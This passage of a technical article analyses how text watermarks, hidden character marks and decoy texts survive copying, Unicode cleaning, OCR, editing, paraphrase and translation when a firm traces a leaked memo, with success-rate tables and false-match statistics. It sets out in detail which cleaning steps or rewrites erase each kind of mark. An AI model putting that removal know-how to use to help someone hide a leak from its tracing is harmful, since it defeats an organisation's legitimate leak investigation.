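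Vendors would first need rules for registering keys, including a way to verify the identity of the firm registering each key. Even a firm that registers honestly could put character marks into its press releases or website and receive an alert whenever somebody pasted a passage into a chatbot. The system would then track readers of public information. A vendor could require organisations to register only confidential documents, but it couldn't easily check this if it received only public keys.

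Alerts are even more difficult. If an employee uploads the memo through the firm's business account, the firm is the vendor's customer and can reasonably expect to learn who did it. If the upload comes from a private account, the vendor's customer is the user, who might be a reporter trying to verify a leaked memo. The EU code requires vendors that log output to respect the protection of journalists' sources, but it has no such rule for alerts about uploads. A cautious vendor could tell the firm only that the memo was uploaded and when, and disclose the account only in response to a court order.

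The vendor also has to choose between blocking the upload and reporting it silently. Blocking keeps the model from processing the document, but the user learns that something in the document identified it. A silent alert gives the firm time to investigate, but the model still summarises the memo.

A vendor would want protection from claims by users whose legitimate requests it had blocked, and by organisations whose marked documents it had missed. In the ransomware trial, the proxy blocked every request after the first match, which is sensible for one infected machine. But if 1,000 employees shared a proxy, one of them pasting in a marked memo could stop everyone's work.

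A company that runs the filter on its own proxy avoids most of these negotiations because it keeps its own keys, sets its own rules, and sends the alerts to its own security team. This version is the easiest to introduce, but it can't detect when a recipient pastes the memo into ChatGPT on a personal phone.

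## What copying, reformatting and character cleaning destroy

The office-closures memo may pass through a mail program, a word processor, a clipboard and a web form before it reaches a forum or an AI vendor's filter. Each can change characters without changing the words. Whether the firm can still read the identifier depends on which characters carried it.

Raz and colleagues hid an HMAC tag in 100 texts with each of their four methods, then ran programs that simulate twelve kinds of change. A text counted as a success only if they recovered the whole tag. Eleven of the changes don't alter the words, and the twelfth, a paraphrase by a language model, destroyed every mark.

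| Change | Look-alike spaces | Zero-width characters | Cyrillic letters | Generated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying: copy and paste, new line breaks, curly quotation marks, trimmed line ends (four separate tests) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Platform cleaning: Unicode normalisation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Platform cleaning: all spacing reduced to single ordinary spaces | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
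| Platform cleaning: format characters removed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Deliberate cleaning: zero-width characters removed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Deliberate cleaning: look-alike letters changed to Latin | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Deliberate cleaning: plain ASCII only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |

The normalisation in this test, called NFKC, replaces variants of a character with the standard form. Unicode treats the four unusual spaces as variants of the ordinary one, so the mark disappears. A Cyrillic "a" stays because Unicode treats it as a separate letter. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, checked much longer lists of look-alikes and found that NFKC kept 93% of the pairs whose characters come from different scripts. Unicode classes zero-width characters as format characters, and some security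 software removes that whole class.

ASCII is a set of 128 characters that covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. It contains none of the characters that carry the three character-based marks. Generated text is almost entirely ASCII, so 98 of the 100 decoys survived.

Removing capitals and punctuation breaks the GPT-2 decoder but not the decoders for spaces and zero-width characters, which ignore everything else in the text. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "The" and "the", so its decoder goes wrong at the first difference.

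The figure for Cyrillic letters is 8% because lower-casing changes which letters the decoder counts, even though a Cyrillic letter stays Cyrillic. T, B, H, K and M carry a bit only as capitals. In "The Leeds office will close", the T holds the first bit. The decoder skips a lower-case "t", so every later bit moves up one place. A capital Y causes the opposite error, because it becomes a letter that the decoder wrongly counts. A text normally survives only if none of these six capitals occurs in the roughly 400 characters that hold the payload.

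### Copying through real programs

The 100% result for copy and paste comes from a program that applied the same rule to all 100 texts, so it is little more than one test repeated 100 times. Raz and colleagues describe their changes as approximations. Nemecek and colleagues assume the opposite, that copying removes all zero-width characters, and call this the pessimistic case.

Programs differ in which marks they preserve. Hellmeier and colleagues copied a sample text with each of ten kinds of character mark into common applications and back. Their look-alike spaces survived Word, email, Teams, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and X, as did look-alike letters. StegCloak's zero-width characters failed in Teams, and two other zero-width tools, which put their characters at the beginning or end of the text, failed in four places each. Only the look-alike spaces survived in PDF files, and whether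 they did depended on the program used to open the file.

Results for one invisible character don't carry over to another. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) reports that tag characters, a different invisible set, survived PDF, Word, Google Docs, Slack and email, but not posts on X or some versions of Apple Notes. A firm should therefore test whether a mark survives its own mail system and chat program before relying on it.

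Aiersilan and colleagues also found signs that some AI services remove such characters before the model reads the text. OpenAI's GPT-5 models never reacted to them, although earlier GPT-4 models did. A vendor that removes these characters from uploads has to run the canary filter before cleaning the text, or the filter will find nothing.

The memo's language also affects how well a mark survives copying. Latin letters have many look-alikes, so an English text still has room for a mark after copying has removed the zero-width characters. After that removal, Nemecek and colleagues' detector, which also had the original text, needed about two characters of English to detect a mark but 93 of Lao. It only had to detect that a mark was present, so an identifier would need more text in either language.

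### Several marks in one text

Raz and colleagues also applied sequences of changes to texts with several marks, only one of which had to survive. Their sequence for deliberate cleaning removes zero-width characters, changes look-alike letters back to Latin ones and then deletes everything outside ASCII.

| Marks in the text | Ordinary copying | Platform cleaning | Deliberate cleaning | All three in that order |
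|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated wording only | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Generated wording, zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Generated wording and all three character marks | 98% | 98% | 0% | 96% |

Adding look-alike spaces to the third combination cut recovery under deliberate cleaning from 97% to 0%. If a decoy begins "The landlord refused" and the firm replaces both spaces with thin spaces, deleting all non-ASCII characters leaves "Thelandlordrefused". GPT-2 splits that string into different tokens, so the decoder can't follow the original word choices.

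More cleaning can make the identifier easier to read. In the last column, Unicode normalisation had already turned the thin spaces into ordinary ones, so the later step had no thin spaces left to delete, and the wording survived in 96% of texts.

Raz and colleagues conclude that a firm should add a mark to generated text only if removing the mark restores that text exactly. Zero-width characters always meet this condition, because deleting them leaves only the generated text. Look-alike spaces meet it when the firm's own decoder changes them back to ordinary spaces, but not when another program deletes them.

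By this reasoning, Cyrillic letters are also risky. The chain for deliberate cleaning restores the Latin letters before the deletion, and Raz and colleagues did not test the combinations with the deletion alone. If the deletion removes Cyrillic letters as it removes thin spaces, the marked sentence "The Leeds office will close" becomes "Th Leeds ffic will close", and the decoder again cannot read the wording. In that case the 97%, like the 96%, depends on a favourable order of steps.

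A firm could avoid this by adding only zero-width characters to its decoys. It would lose little protection, since the wording survived nearly everything that the Cyrillic letters survived. But the vendor would have to run the slower GPT-2 decoder whenever a platform removed the zero-width characters.

### Partial damage and error correction

In almost all of these tests, a change either left a text's mark intact or made the mark unreadable. Raz and colleagues infer that error correction can't help, because there are no slightly damaged identifiers to repair. They therefore didn't test it or count how many individual bits survived.

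The inference holds for a program that treats the whole file the same way. If normalisation replaces every thin space, it removes the tag even if the file contains ten copies. Raz and colleagues' own results contain an exception, though. If the six troublesome capitals occur at random, a survival rate of 8% implies an average of about 2.5 of them in the stretch that holds the payload. Nearly all of the 144 bits were still in the text, but in the wrong places. They suggest preventing this shift by using only letter pairs that work in both upper and lower case.

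Ordinary copying can also do partial damage. When Hellmeier and colleagues copied text out of Adobe Acrobat Reader, only some of the unusual spaces became ordinary ones. If the program always replaces the same one of the four kinds, the firm can work out which spaces were lost, because every ordinary space in the marked stretch must have been of that kind. If the losses are scattered, an error-correcting code could restore them, and the memo has plenty of spare spaces for one.

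*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) describes a code in which a pattern of 15 spaces carries an 11-bit message. The verifier can still recover the message after an edit alters the pattern.

Generated wording is harder to repair, because after a single wrong token an ordinary error-correcting code receives mostly random bits. Newer schemes try to stop the damage from spreading. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) lists several that add error-correcting codes or decode the text in overlapping sections. In *STEAD*, the diffusion model fills in several words independently in the same pass, so a wrong word damages only its own bits. The scheme also repeats the message so that those bits can be recovered from other words.

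### Excerpts

Many leaks consist of a few quoted sentences. *Fine-grain watermarking for intellectual property protection* (2019) describes such short excerpts as very common when people copy text without permission. Raz and colleagues accept that repeating the tag might help with excerpts, but they did not test any, so the effect on their marks can only be inferred from where the bits are.

If the leaker posts only the fifth and sixth of the memo's ten paragraphs, the excerpt will contain none of the look-alike spaces or Cyrillic letters, which are all near the beginning. An excerpt from the middle of a decoy would also lack the words that carry the tag.

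The zero-width characters are spread over the whole memo, so the excerpt contains about 14 of the 72, and the decoder would not return a valid tag. But the firm can use the original memo to work out which part of the tag these characters belong to. They hold 28 bits, and the chance that any of the other 999 copies has the same 28 bits there is about one in 270,000, so the firm could still identify the copy. An AI vendor with ten million tags and no way to tell where the fragment belongs would find about two matches by chance.

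Two studies measured marks that repeat throughout a text. Hellmeier and colleagues hid the four-letter message "John" in a million Wikipedia articles, then replaced a block of each article with a single letter. The remaining text is a reasonable stand-in for an excerpt, although it is often in two separate pieces.

| Share of the text removed | Look-alike spaces, message repeated | StegCloak, message in one place |
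|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 48% |
| 90% | 34% | 8% |

Repetition helps only if the message is short. With a 455-character message, removing a tenth of the text reduced recovery for the look-alike spaces to 1%.

*Fine-grain watermarking for intellectual property protection* describes a method that hides 64 bits by changing both letters and spaces, and repeats them through the text so that a short excerpt can contain them all. In 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, one repeat took 101 characters on average, and a paragraph or less was enough 94.5% of the time. An excerpt may begin in the middle of a repeat, so the verifier tries each of the 64 possible starting points.

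At the same rate, a 128-bit tag would need about 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. Trying 128 starting points would make an accidental match 128 times as likely, but the chance would still be negligible for a tag of that length.

This method packs three bits into each space by using more kinds of space, including the unreliable four-per-em space. In Hellmeier and colleagues' test, it failed in Word, PDF, email and X. Their own method would need about 140 words of the memo for a 16-byte tag, but it survived all of these except some PDF readers. For a memo that the firm sends by email, their method is probably the better choice, even though it needs a longer excerpt.

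### Screenshots

A screenshot contains pixels instead of characters, so searching or decoding its text requires optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image back into text. Zero-width characters don't appear in the image, so OCR can't recover them. OCR set to English would almost certainly read a Cyrillic "e" as a Latin one.

Hellmeier and colleagues suggest that a program might recover look-alike spaces from a scan by measuring their widths, depending on the font and the image quality, but they did not test this. The spaces they consider inconspicuous are between about a fifth and a third as wide as the font size, or about three to five pixels in 16-pixel text.

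A decoy's wording appears in the image, but the decoder works only if every relevant word is read correctly. In tests reported by *AIRRI* (2026), the OCR program EasyOCR misread about 7% of characters in clean images of documents. If errors were independent, it would read 120 characters perfectly only about once in 6,000 attempts. A program that made one error per 1,000 characters would read the 20 to 45 words that carry a tag perfectly about 76–89% of the time.

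The firm hardly needs the decoder, however. It has a copy of every decoy, and each decoy's text is unique, so an ordinary search that tolerates a few wrong letters would find the source, even from an excerpt taken from the middle. Only a verifier without the decoys, such as an AI vendor, depends on the hidden tag.

Other marks are made for images. *CoreMark* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides data by slightly changing the thickness of strokes in printed letters. A firm could use this for memos it sends as PDFs. Unlike character marks, these marks can survive in a picture but disappear when someone copies the text. For this reason, *TRACE* (2026), which also marks letter shapes, does not cover OCR and names marks in the wording as the only known kind that can withstand it.

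### Retyping

A recipient who retypes the memo produces only ordinary characters. Hellmeier and colleagues tested retyping with all ten of their character marks, and none survived.

A decoy's tag would survive retyping if the typist copied the first 20 to 45 words exactly, including every capital and comma. Marks that don't depend on exact characters, such as different versions of whole paragraphs, should survive better. A watermark in the model's word choices should also survive a few typing mistakes, because a wrong word affects only its own contribution to the watermark score and those of the next few words, out of about 800 words in the memo.

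## What editing, paraphrase and translation destroy

Retyping the office-closures memo keeps its wording, but a leaker can also change the wording by swapping a few words, asking a chatbot to rewrite the memo or posting a French translation.

Changing a few words can make a decoy's tag unreadable. The tag depends on the first 20 to 45 words, and one wrong token corrupts everything after it. If somebody replaced 10% of a decoy's words at random, the opening would stay unchanged only about 1–12% of the time.

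Whether character marks survive depends on the edit. Replacing "close" with "shut" doesn't change the spaces around the word, so a tag in look-alike spaces survives. Deleting a word and its space near the beginning removes one digit of the tag, and a verifier without the original memo can't tell which digit is missing. Tags in look-alike letters are more fragile, because a replacement word usually has a different number of letters with look-alikes, which shifts all the later bits.

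Identifiers based on different versions of whole paragraphs should survive light editing best, because the firm only has to work out which of its 32 versions an edited paragraph most resembles.

### Replacing some of the words

A watermark in a model's word choices loses its votes gradually as the text is edited. In WeaveMark, each token's votes depend on that token and the two before it, so replacing one token can spoil the votes of three. Randomly replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 73% of the votes intact (0.9³).

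Park and colleagues replaced tokens with synonyms in 200-token texts and measured how often WeaveMark still gave the whole identifier.

| Tokens replaced | Votes intact (calculated) | 16-bit identifier | 24-bit identifier | 32-bit identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 86.0% | 60.1% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 44.2% | 14.4% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 34% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0% |

BiMark recovered only 30.7% of 16-bit identifiers after 10% of the tokens had changed, and 6.6% after 20%. After 30% had changed, Qu and colleagues' method with strong green lists recovered 9.6%, slightly more than WeaveMark. Qu's method did better partly because its votes depend on only one preceding token, so each edit does less damage.

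When Park and colleagues increased the number of preceding tokens from two to four in a test with another model, recovery after 20% substitution fell from 40.7% to 9.9%. Recovery from unedited texts was equally good with both settings.

Edits do much less harm when they are all in one place. If a leaker cuts off the end of the memo or adds paragraphs of their own, the remaining words still have the same neighbours. The next table shows recovery of 16-bit identifiers from 200-token texts after 20% of the text was changed.

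| Change | WeaveMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered insertions | 84.5% | 26.2% |
| Scattered deletions | 73.0% | 15.5% |
| Insertions, deletions and substitutions in equal numbers | 77.4% | 19.8% |
| Part of the text cut off | 98.4% | 65.6% |
| Unmarked writing mixed in | 95.7% | 49.8% |

If half the tokens in an 800-token memo can vary as freely as normal, then by the earlier estimate an identifier is about as easy to recover from the memo as from a 200-token test text. A 16-bit identifier should therefore usually survive a colleague's light edit, but probably not an edit that changes every third word.

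### A guarantee for up to 17 edits

Qu and colleagues proved that their method, with 20 bits in 200 tokens, still gives the right identifier after any 17 insertions, deletions or substitutions per paragraph, on average. That is 8.5% of the tokens, and it holds even if the edits hit the worst possible places. Each edit can change only a few votes, so too few edits can't overturn more segments than the Reed–Solomon code can repair.

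The guarantee seems to require a strong watermark, which affects the writing. In *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) found that Qu and colleagues' method raised the perplexity of 200-token texts from 7.8 to about 33, so the wording was far less natural. With weaker green lists, Park and colleagues recovered only 19.6% of 16-bit identifiers after replacing 10% of the tokens.

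The proof gives no guarantee beyond the limit. Jiang and colleagues mixed unmarked writing into texts with 36-bit payloads while keeping the total length at 400 tokens. When 20% of the text was unmarked, the bit accuracy of Qu and colleagues' method fell from 100% to 61%. The accuracy of MirrorMark, Jiang and colleagues' own method, fell only from 99% to 97%, and was still 93% when 40% of the text was unmarked. *HiMark* reports almost the same accuracy for 32 bits in 400 tokens: 98% with no unmarked text, 96% with 20% and 93% with 40%.

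MirrorMark did much worse with scattered edits in a test by Gloaguen and colleagues. After they deleted 10% of the words from texts with 32-bit payloads, MirrorMark read only 54% of the bits correctly, compared with 71% for their own method. This is probably because MirrorMark assigns each new token to whichever part of the payload has had the fewest so far, so one missing word can change the assignments that follow. It restarts the count periodically to limit the damage, but with a 36-bit payload in 18 parts, one edit can still disturb up to 31 tokens. If every tenth word is missing, hardly any stretch of that length is undamaged.

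### Why the paraphrase results disagree

A paraphrase changes most of the wording at once. In tests by Raz and colleagues, paraphrasing destroyed every character mark, because the paraphrasing model writes new characters, and every decoy's tag, because the decoder for decoys needs the exact words.

Published results for multi-bit watermarks vary widely. Jiang and colleagues found bit accuracy between 51% and 62% for every method they tested, where guessing would give 50%. *HiMark* reports 90%.

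Three of the studies used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with separate settings, from 0 to 100, for how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text. Jiang and colleagues used PEGASUS, an older model designed for summarising, and Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. Several studies tested the same two older methods, which makes their results easier to compare. The last three columns show bit accuracy after paraphrase.

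| Study | Paraphraser | Payload and length | Yoo, Ahn and Kwak's method | BiMark | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HiMark* | DIPPER, words 10, order 10 | 32 bits, 300 tokens | 50–53% | 52% | 90% |
| Park and colleagues | DIPPER, words 20, order 20 | 16 bits, 200 tokens | 74–81% | 82% | 78% |
| Chen and colleagues | DIPPER, words 20, order 20 | 24 bits, 200 tokens | 65% | 69% | 70–78% |
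| Jiang and colleagues | PEGASUS | 36 bits, 400 tokens | 57% | Not tested | 51–54% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 32 bits, 250–350 tokens | 51% | 50% | 51% |

The strength of the rewriting is a likely reason for the gap between the 90% result and those near 50%. HiMark's test used the mildest DIPPER settings in the table, whereas GPT-5-mini could rewrite everything. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, since HiMark had only nine tokens for each bit and Jiang and colleagues had about 11.

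HiMark also marks text more strongly than most methods. At each step it draws 2,048 candidates from the model and keeps at most ten, chosen for how well they fit the required bit. The votes in its texts are therefore very one-sided, and many can flip without changing the majority.

Mild paraphrasing reduced BiMark to 52% in HiMark's test, but Chen and colleagues measured 69% after stronger paraphrasing with slightly less text per bit. They used a version of BiMark with twice the usual number of rounds, which accounts for some of the difference. Perhaps the paraphraser changed more in HiMark's test than its settings suggest, which would make the 90% more impressive. Or the test may have been unfair to the older methods. Some of their scores are hard to explain, such as 20% for Yoo, Ahn and Kwak's method on short texts with deletions, since random guesses would score 50%. The program may have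 counted bits without any votes as wrong.

HiMark's 90% is therefore good evidence that a strong watermark can survive a light paraphrase, but only weak evidence that HiMark outperforms other methods. A leaker who wants to disguise the memo will probably paste it into a chatbot and ask for a new version. In the test closest to that, which used GPT-5-mini, none of the seven methods did noticeably better than guessing. None of the other studies in the table tested HiMark, so nobody has shown how well it would survive a chatbot rewrite.

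*HiMark* includes one test with human editors, who revised 300 texts by hand to try to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning. The detector still read 87% of the bits correctly. If each text carried an eight-bit identifier, the usual length in the paper, and the errors were independent, about a third of the identifiers would have survived intact.

### Error correction under mild paraphrase

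Bit accuracy alone doesn't show whether the firm can recover an identifier. In the test by Park and colleagues, BiMark read 82% of the bits correctly and WeaveMark 78%, but BiMark recovered only 9.8% of the identifiers, while WeaveMark recovered 49.0%. WeaveMark recovered more because of its error-correcting code, as it did with unedited text.

Changing words did more damage than changing their order. WeaveMark recovered 59.1% of the 16-bit identifiers with DIPPER set to 20 for words and 0 for order, and 86.9% with those settings reversed. The votes depend only on short runs of words, many of which survive reordering.

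So after a mild paraphrase, the firm might have a 50% chance of reading a 16-bit identifier from the memo. For a 32-bit identifier, which WeaveMark stores in two blocks, the chance would be about 25% if the blocks failed independently.

### Finding the nearest registered identifier

A payload with a few wrong bits can still be useful if the firm compares it with its registry. Suppose the firm has given each of the 1,000 recipients a random 32-bit identifier, and the detector reads each bit correctly 90% of the time, as in HiMark's test. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 32 bits are right is

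0.9^32 ≈ 3.4%.

On average, about three bits are wrong. An innocent recipient's identifier is unrelated to the leaked text, so it differs from the recovered payload in about 16 places. The chance that a given innocent identifier differs in three places or fewer is about 1.3 in a million, and the chance that at least one of the 999 does is about one in 780. With three wrong bits, the firm can therefore be fairly confident that the nearest identifier is the right one.

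| Wrong bits | How often this happens | Innocent identifiers at least as close, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 37% | 0.0001 or fewer |
| 3 | 23% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.06 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.27 |
| 7 or more | 4% | 1 or more |

The detector reads the whole payload correctly in only one text out of 29, but the right identifier is still the closest match about 95% of the time. That rate depends heavily on the size of the registry. An AI vendor with ten million registered identifiers would find about 13 wrong ones within three bits of the payload.

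After paraphrase, Jiang and colleagues measured at most 62% bit accuracy over 36 bits, which means about 14 bits are wrong. An innocent recipient's identifier differs from the recovered bits in 18 places on average, but about 120 of the 999 innocent recipients would match at least as well as a leaker with 14 wrong bits. The leaker's identifier would be closer than all the others only about 3% of the time.

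Even the 62%, which comes from Qu and colleagues' method, may be too high. On the same paraphrased texts, that method's test for the presence of a watermark did worse than chance, giving the unmarked text the higher score in about two thirds of comparisons.

Real errors are not independent, either. A paraphraser may rewrite one paragraph completely and barely change the next, and some bits start with fewer votes than others. As a result, some texts would have no wrong bits and others far too many. More than the example's 3.4% of payloads would have no errors, but the nearest identifier would probably be right less than 95% of the time.

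### When only the watermark's presence survives

After a text is paraphrased, a detector may still find the watermark when it can no longer read the identifier. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best version of MirrorMark detected 57.8% of the texts paraphrased by PEGASUS, but it read only 54% of their bits correctly.

The program detects the watermark by adding up weak evidence from all 400 tokens, but to read the identifier it has to choose the right value for each of 18 parts, with only about 22 tokens for each. The firm might therefore find the watermark without learning whose copy it was.

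More text would help in principle, but the noise also grows with length, so raising bit accuracy from 54% to 90% would take very roughly 140 times as much text. That is about 55,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

### Translation

If the leaker posts the memo in French, the detector for the English watermark finds nothing because the words are different. But the firm can translate the text back into English and check it for the watermark. Two studies tested translation from English to French and back.

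Park and colleagues recovered 36.6% of 16-bit identifiers from 200-token texts with WeaveMark, while none of the earlier methods recovered more than 4.0%. Among the changes Park and colleagues tested with 16-bit identifiers, only replacing 30% of the tokens reduced WeaveMark's recovery rate further.

Chen and colleagues hid 24 bits in 200 tokens and measured bit accuracy between 57% and 78% after translation, depending on the method. For each method, translation did roughly as much damage as replacing, inserting or deleting 20% of the tokens. At 78%, about five of the recovered bits are wrong, and about three of the 999 innocent recipients would have identifiers that match those bits at least as well as the leaker's does. The firm would therefore have a shortlist of about four people, not a single name.

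These results may be too optimistic for a real leak. Chen and colleagues used small open translation models, which often stay close to the original sentence structure. A chatbot asked for natural French would probably rearrange the sentences more, and the firm's own translation back into English would change the text further.

Translation would remove every character mark and the decoy's tag. But each decoy has its own content, so the firm could still recognise a translated decoy by its meaning. This doesn't work for 1,000 versions of the same memo, because they all mean the same thing.

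### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text, so a watermark placed in the meaning might survive it. SemStamp, which Zhang and colleagues describe alongside their own method, watermarks whole sentences instead of individual words. It uses an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

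The program divides all possible lists into regions, and a secret key determines which regions are allowed for the next sentence. The model then writes candidate sentences until one falls into an allowed region. "The Leeds office will close in March" and "Leeds is shutting its office in March" should usually fall into the same region, so replacing one with the other usually preserves the mark.

A later version, k-SemStamp, bases the regions on clusters of similar sentences to make the method more robust for the same amount of work. *PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims for robustness without changing the model's average output.

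SemStamp is a presence watermark, and adapting it to identify recipients would be difficult because a memo has so few sentences. At 20 words per sentence, the 600-word memo has 30 sentences, or three for each bit of a ten-bit identifier. If a paraphrase leaves 80% of the sentences in the right region, a majority vote among three sentences recovers a given bit about 90% of the time, but all ten bits only about a third of the time. The program also can't reject sentences freely if the memo has to announce a particular closure on a particular date.

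### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it without making the text worse. Their proof relies on two assumptions about the person who wants to remove it:

- They can judge whether a text is still a good response to the original request.
- They can make small random changes that fairly often keep the quality, and enough such changes can lead from any good text to practically any other.

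If the person makes a long series of these changes and keeps only those that don't reduce the quality, the text eventually becomes practically a random choice from all the good texts, regardless of the starting point. A useful detector rarely flags a random good text, because that would be a false alarm, so it will rarely flag this text either.

The person removing the watermark doesn't need to know the key or how the watermark works. They only need to be able to recognise a good text, not write one. In the experiments, this approach removed three existing watermarks, including green lists, with a small loss of quality.

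The proof in *Watermarks in the Sand* applies to people who can make as many changes as they like, so it does not rule out watermarks that withstand a limited set of changes, such as Qu and colleagues' 17 edits.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack's assumptions that repeated changes erase all traces of the original text and that automated judges can reliably assess quality. After hundreds of changes, every text still contained traces of the original. The best automated judges were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, and in only 10% if human reviewers also had to find the quality acceptable.

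This weakens the claim that removal is inevitable, but it doesn't help the firm much. The attack is a slow series of small changes, whereas a single rewrite by GPT-5-mini made the identifiers unreadable in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. Ordinary paraphrase is therefore the bigger problem for identifiers, regardless of the theory about presence watermarks.

The first assumption matters more for the memo, because a leaker needs a text that is well written and also reports what the firm actually plans. Changing Leeds to Bristol or March to June would make the leak worthless. A series of changes that preserves quality in this sense can reach any wording, but not a text with different essential facts.

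### Why marks in facts can outlast marks in wording

If each recipient's copy contains a different selection of true details, a faithful paraphrase or translation has to carry those details over. An investigator can then read the mark without the original wording by checking which details are included and which are left out. For example, the text might give the year the Leeds office opened but not the number of desks.

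Zhang and colleagues tested this with SemTrace, in which a hidden instruction asks an AI reviewer to mention 12 selected facts from a manuscript. They had a model paraphrase the finished reviews in two ways. For the neutral version, the model only had to preserve the meaning and the verdict. For the other, they told the model that the review might contain a watermark, but not what it was.

| | Readable positions out of 12 | Marked reviews detected |
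|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023, unedited | 10.8 | 100% |
| ICML 2023, neutral paraphrase | 9.1 | 68% |
| ICML 2023, warned of a watermark | 10.2 | 98% |
| ICLR 2024, unedited | 10.8 | 98% |
| ICLR 2024, neutral paraphrase | 9.5 | 92% |
| ICLR 2024, warned of a watermark | 10.6 | 94% |

Detection fell to 68% in one case because the detector ignores any review with fewer than eight readable positions. Oddly, the warning made the paraphrase less damaging, but the test was too small to conclude much from this. Zhang and colleagues caution that somebody who knew the pairs of facts could do more damage.

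The positions that remained readable were right 98–100% of the time. When a fact is missing, the firm can tell that it can't use that position. This is a big advantage over marks in word choice, where paraphrase produces wrong bits that look like right ones.

Blanks are also easier to allow for. Suppose the firm picks one fact at random from each of 20 pairs for every recipient's memo, and a paraphrase leaves 15 of the 20 readable. The chance that any of the 999 innocent recipients has the same 15 facts is about 3%. But at the lowest accuracy in the test, at least one of the 15 would be wrong about a fifth of the time, so the firm should also consider recipients whose copies differ from the leak in one fact.

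A leaker who suspects such a mark can leave details out. They lose little by omitting unimportant details, which are the ones the firm can vary without depriving other recipients of something they need.

### What a summary leaves

Most WeaveMark identifiers survived summarization. Park and colleagues shortened 200-token texts to 70%, 50% and 30% of their length and recovered 84.9%, 80.3% and 61.5% of the 16-bit identifiers. The best earlier method recovered 35.3%, 21.0% and 9.9%.

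The summaries must have copied a lot of the original wording. At 30%, about 60 tokens remain, and even unedited texts of 50 tokens gave the right identifier only 76% of the time. A reporter who summarizes the memo in their own words would leave much less of the watermark, as a thorough paraphrase does.

Facts used as identifiers survive a summary only if the summary includes them. The reviews in the SemTrace test are a kind of summary, but the hidden instruction told the model which facts to mention. Without that instruction, reviews rarely mentioned those facts.

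The memo has no such instruction for a human reporter. If an article mentions three of the varied details, each chosen from a pair, about 125 of the 1,000 recipients remain possible sources. If it mentions only one, 500 remain. The firm could narrow this down faster by choosing each detail from a longer list. A single detail chosen from 32 would leave about 31 recipients, but all 32 details would have to be true, interesting enough for a reporter to repeat, and unnecessary for the recipients who don't get them.

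## Forged marks, chance matches and what a match proves

A detector that matches the leaked office-closures memo to copy 417 can be wrong in three ways. The match may be a coincidence. Somebody may have put a genuine mark from copy 417 into a different text, or changed the text around it. Somebody without the key may also have imitated the mark. Even a correct match identifies only a copy, and the firm still has to find out who leaked that copy.

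### Testing 1,000 keys

Suppose an AI vendor has given each of 1,000 business customers a separate watermark key and tests a leaked text with all of them. If each test has a probability α of wrongly flagging an innocent customer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tests does so is

1 − (1 − α)^1,000,

or roughly 1,000 × α when α is small. The last column of the table shows how many green tokens an 800-token text needs to reach each threshold if half the vocabulary is green.

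| False-alarm rate per key | Chance of at least one false match with 1,000 keys | Green tokens needed out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 433 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 444 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 468 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 485 |

To keep the overall risk of a chance match at one in a million, the vendor must keep the risk for each test at one in a billion. This stricter limit is easy to meet if the text is strongly marked, since it requires only 17 more green tokens than a limit of one in a million per key.

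The memo has too many fixed dates and addresses to reach the threshold of one in a billion. By the earlier estimate, a green-list watermark would put it only 2.7 standard deviations above chance, and about one in 250 unmarked texts scores that high. If investigators tested the memo against 1,000 customers' keys, about four innocent customers would score as high as the real one. The threshold is six standard deviations, which would require a memo about five times as long.

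An accidental match is practically impossible for the 128-bit tags in character marks, even with ten million tags in the registry.

The expected number of false matches grows with the number of texts checked as well as the number of keys. A vendor that checked a million texts a day against 1,000 keys would run a billion tests, so even with a false-match rate of one in a billion per test, it would get about one false match a day.

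A small error rate can also mislead when an investigator presents it alone. If one in 1,000 innocent copies matches by chance, the firm should expect about one innocent match among its 1,000 recipients, in addition to the leaker's. It would be wrong to tell either matched recipient that they have a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent.

A detector's stated false-alarm rate may be too low. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports large-scale experiments in which the assumptions behind earlier detectors did not hold. When those detectors were set to very low false-alarm rates, the actual rates were much higher than the targets.

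Repetition can cause a chance match. If "Leeds office" occurs 20 times in the memo and the key happens to make "office" green after "Leeds", the detector counts the same chance result 20 times. In an 800-token text, this one phrase makes a chance score of six standard deviations about 20 times as likely. A detector can avoid the error by counting each combination only once.

Sometimes an investigator can tell that a text is marked but not which user it came from. Li and colleagues prove that for some watermarks there is a range of text lengths at which a detector can reliably find the mark but nobody can reliably identify the user. The range grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so it is about twice as wide for a million users as for 1,000.

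### A genuine mark around changed words

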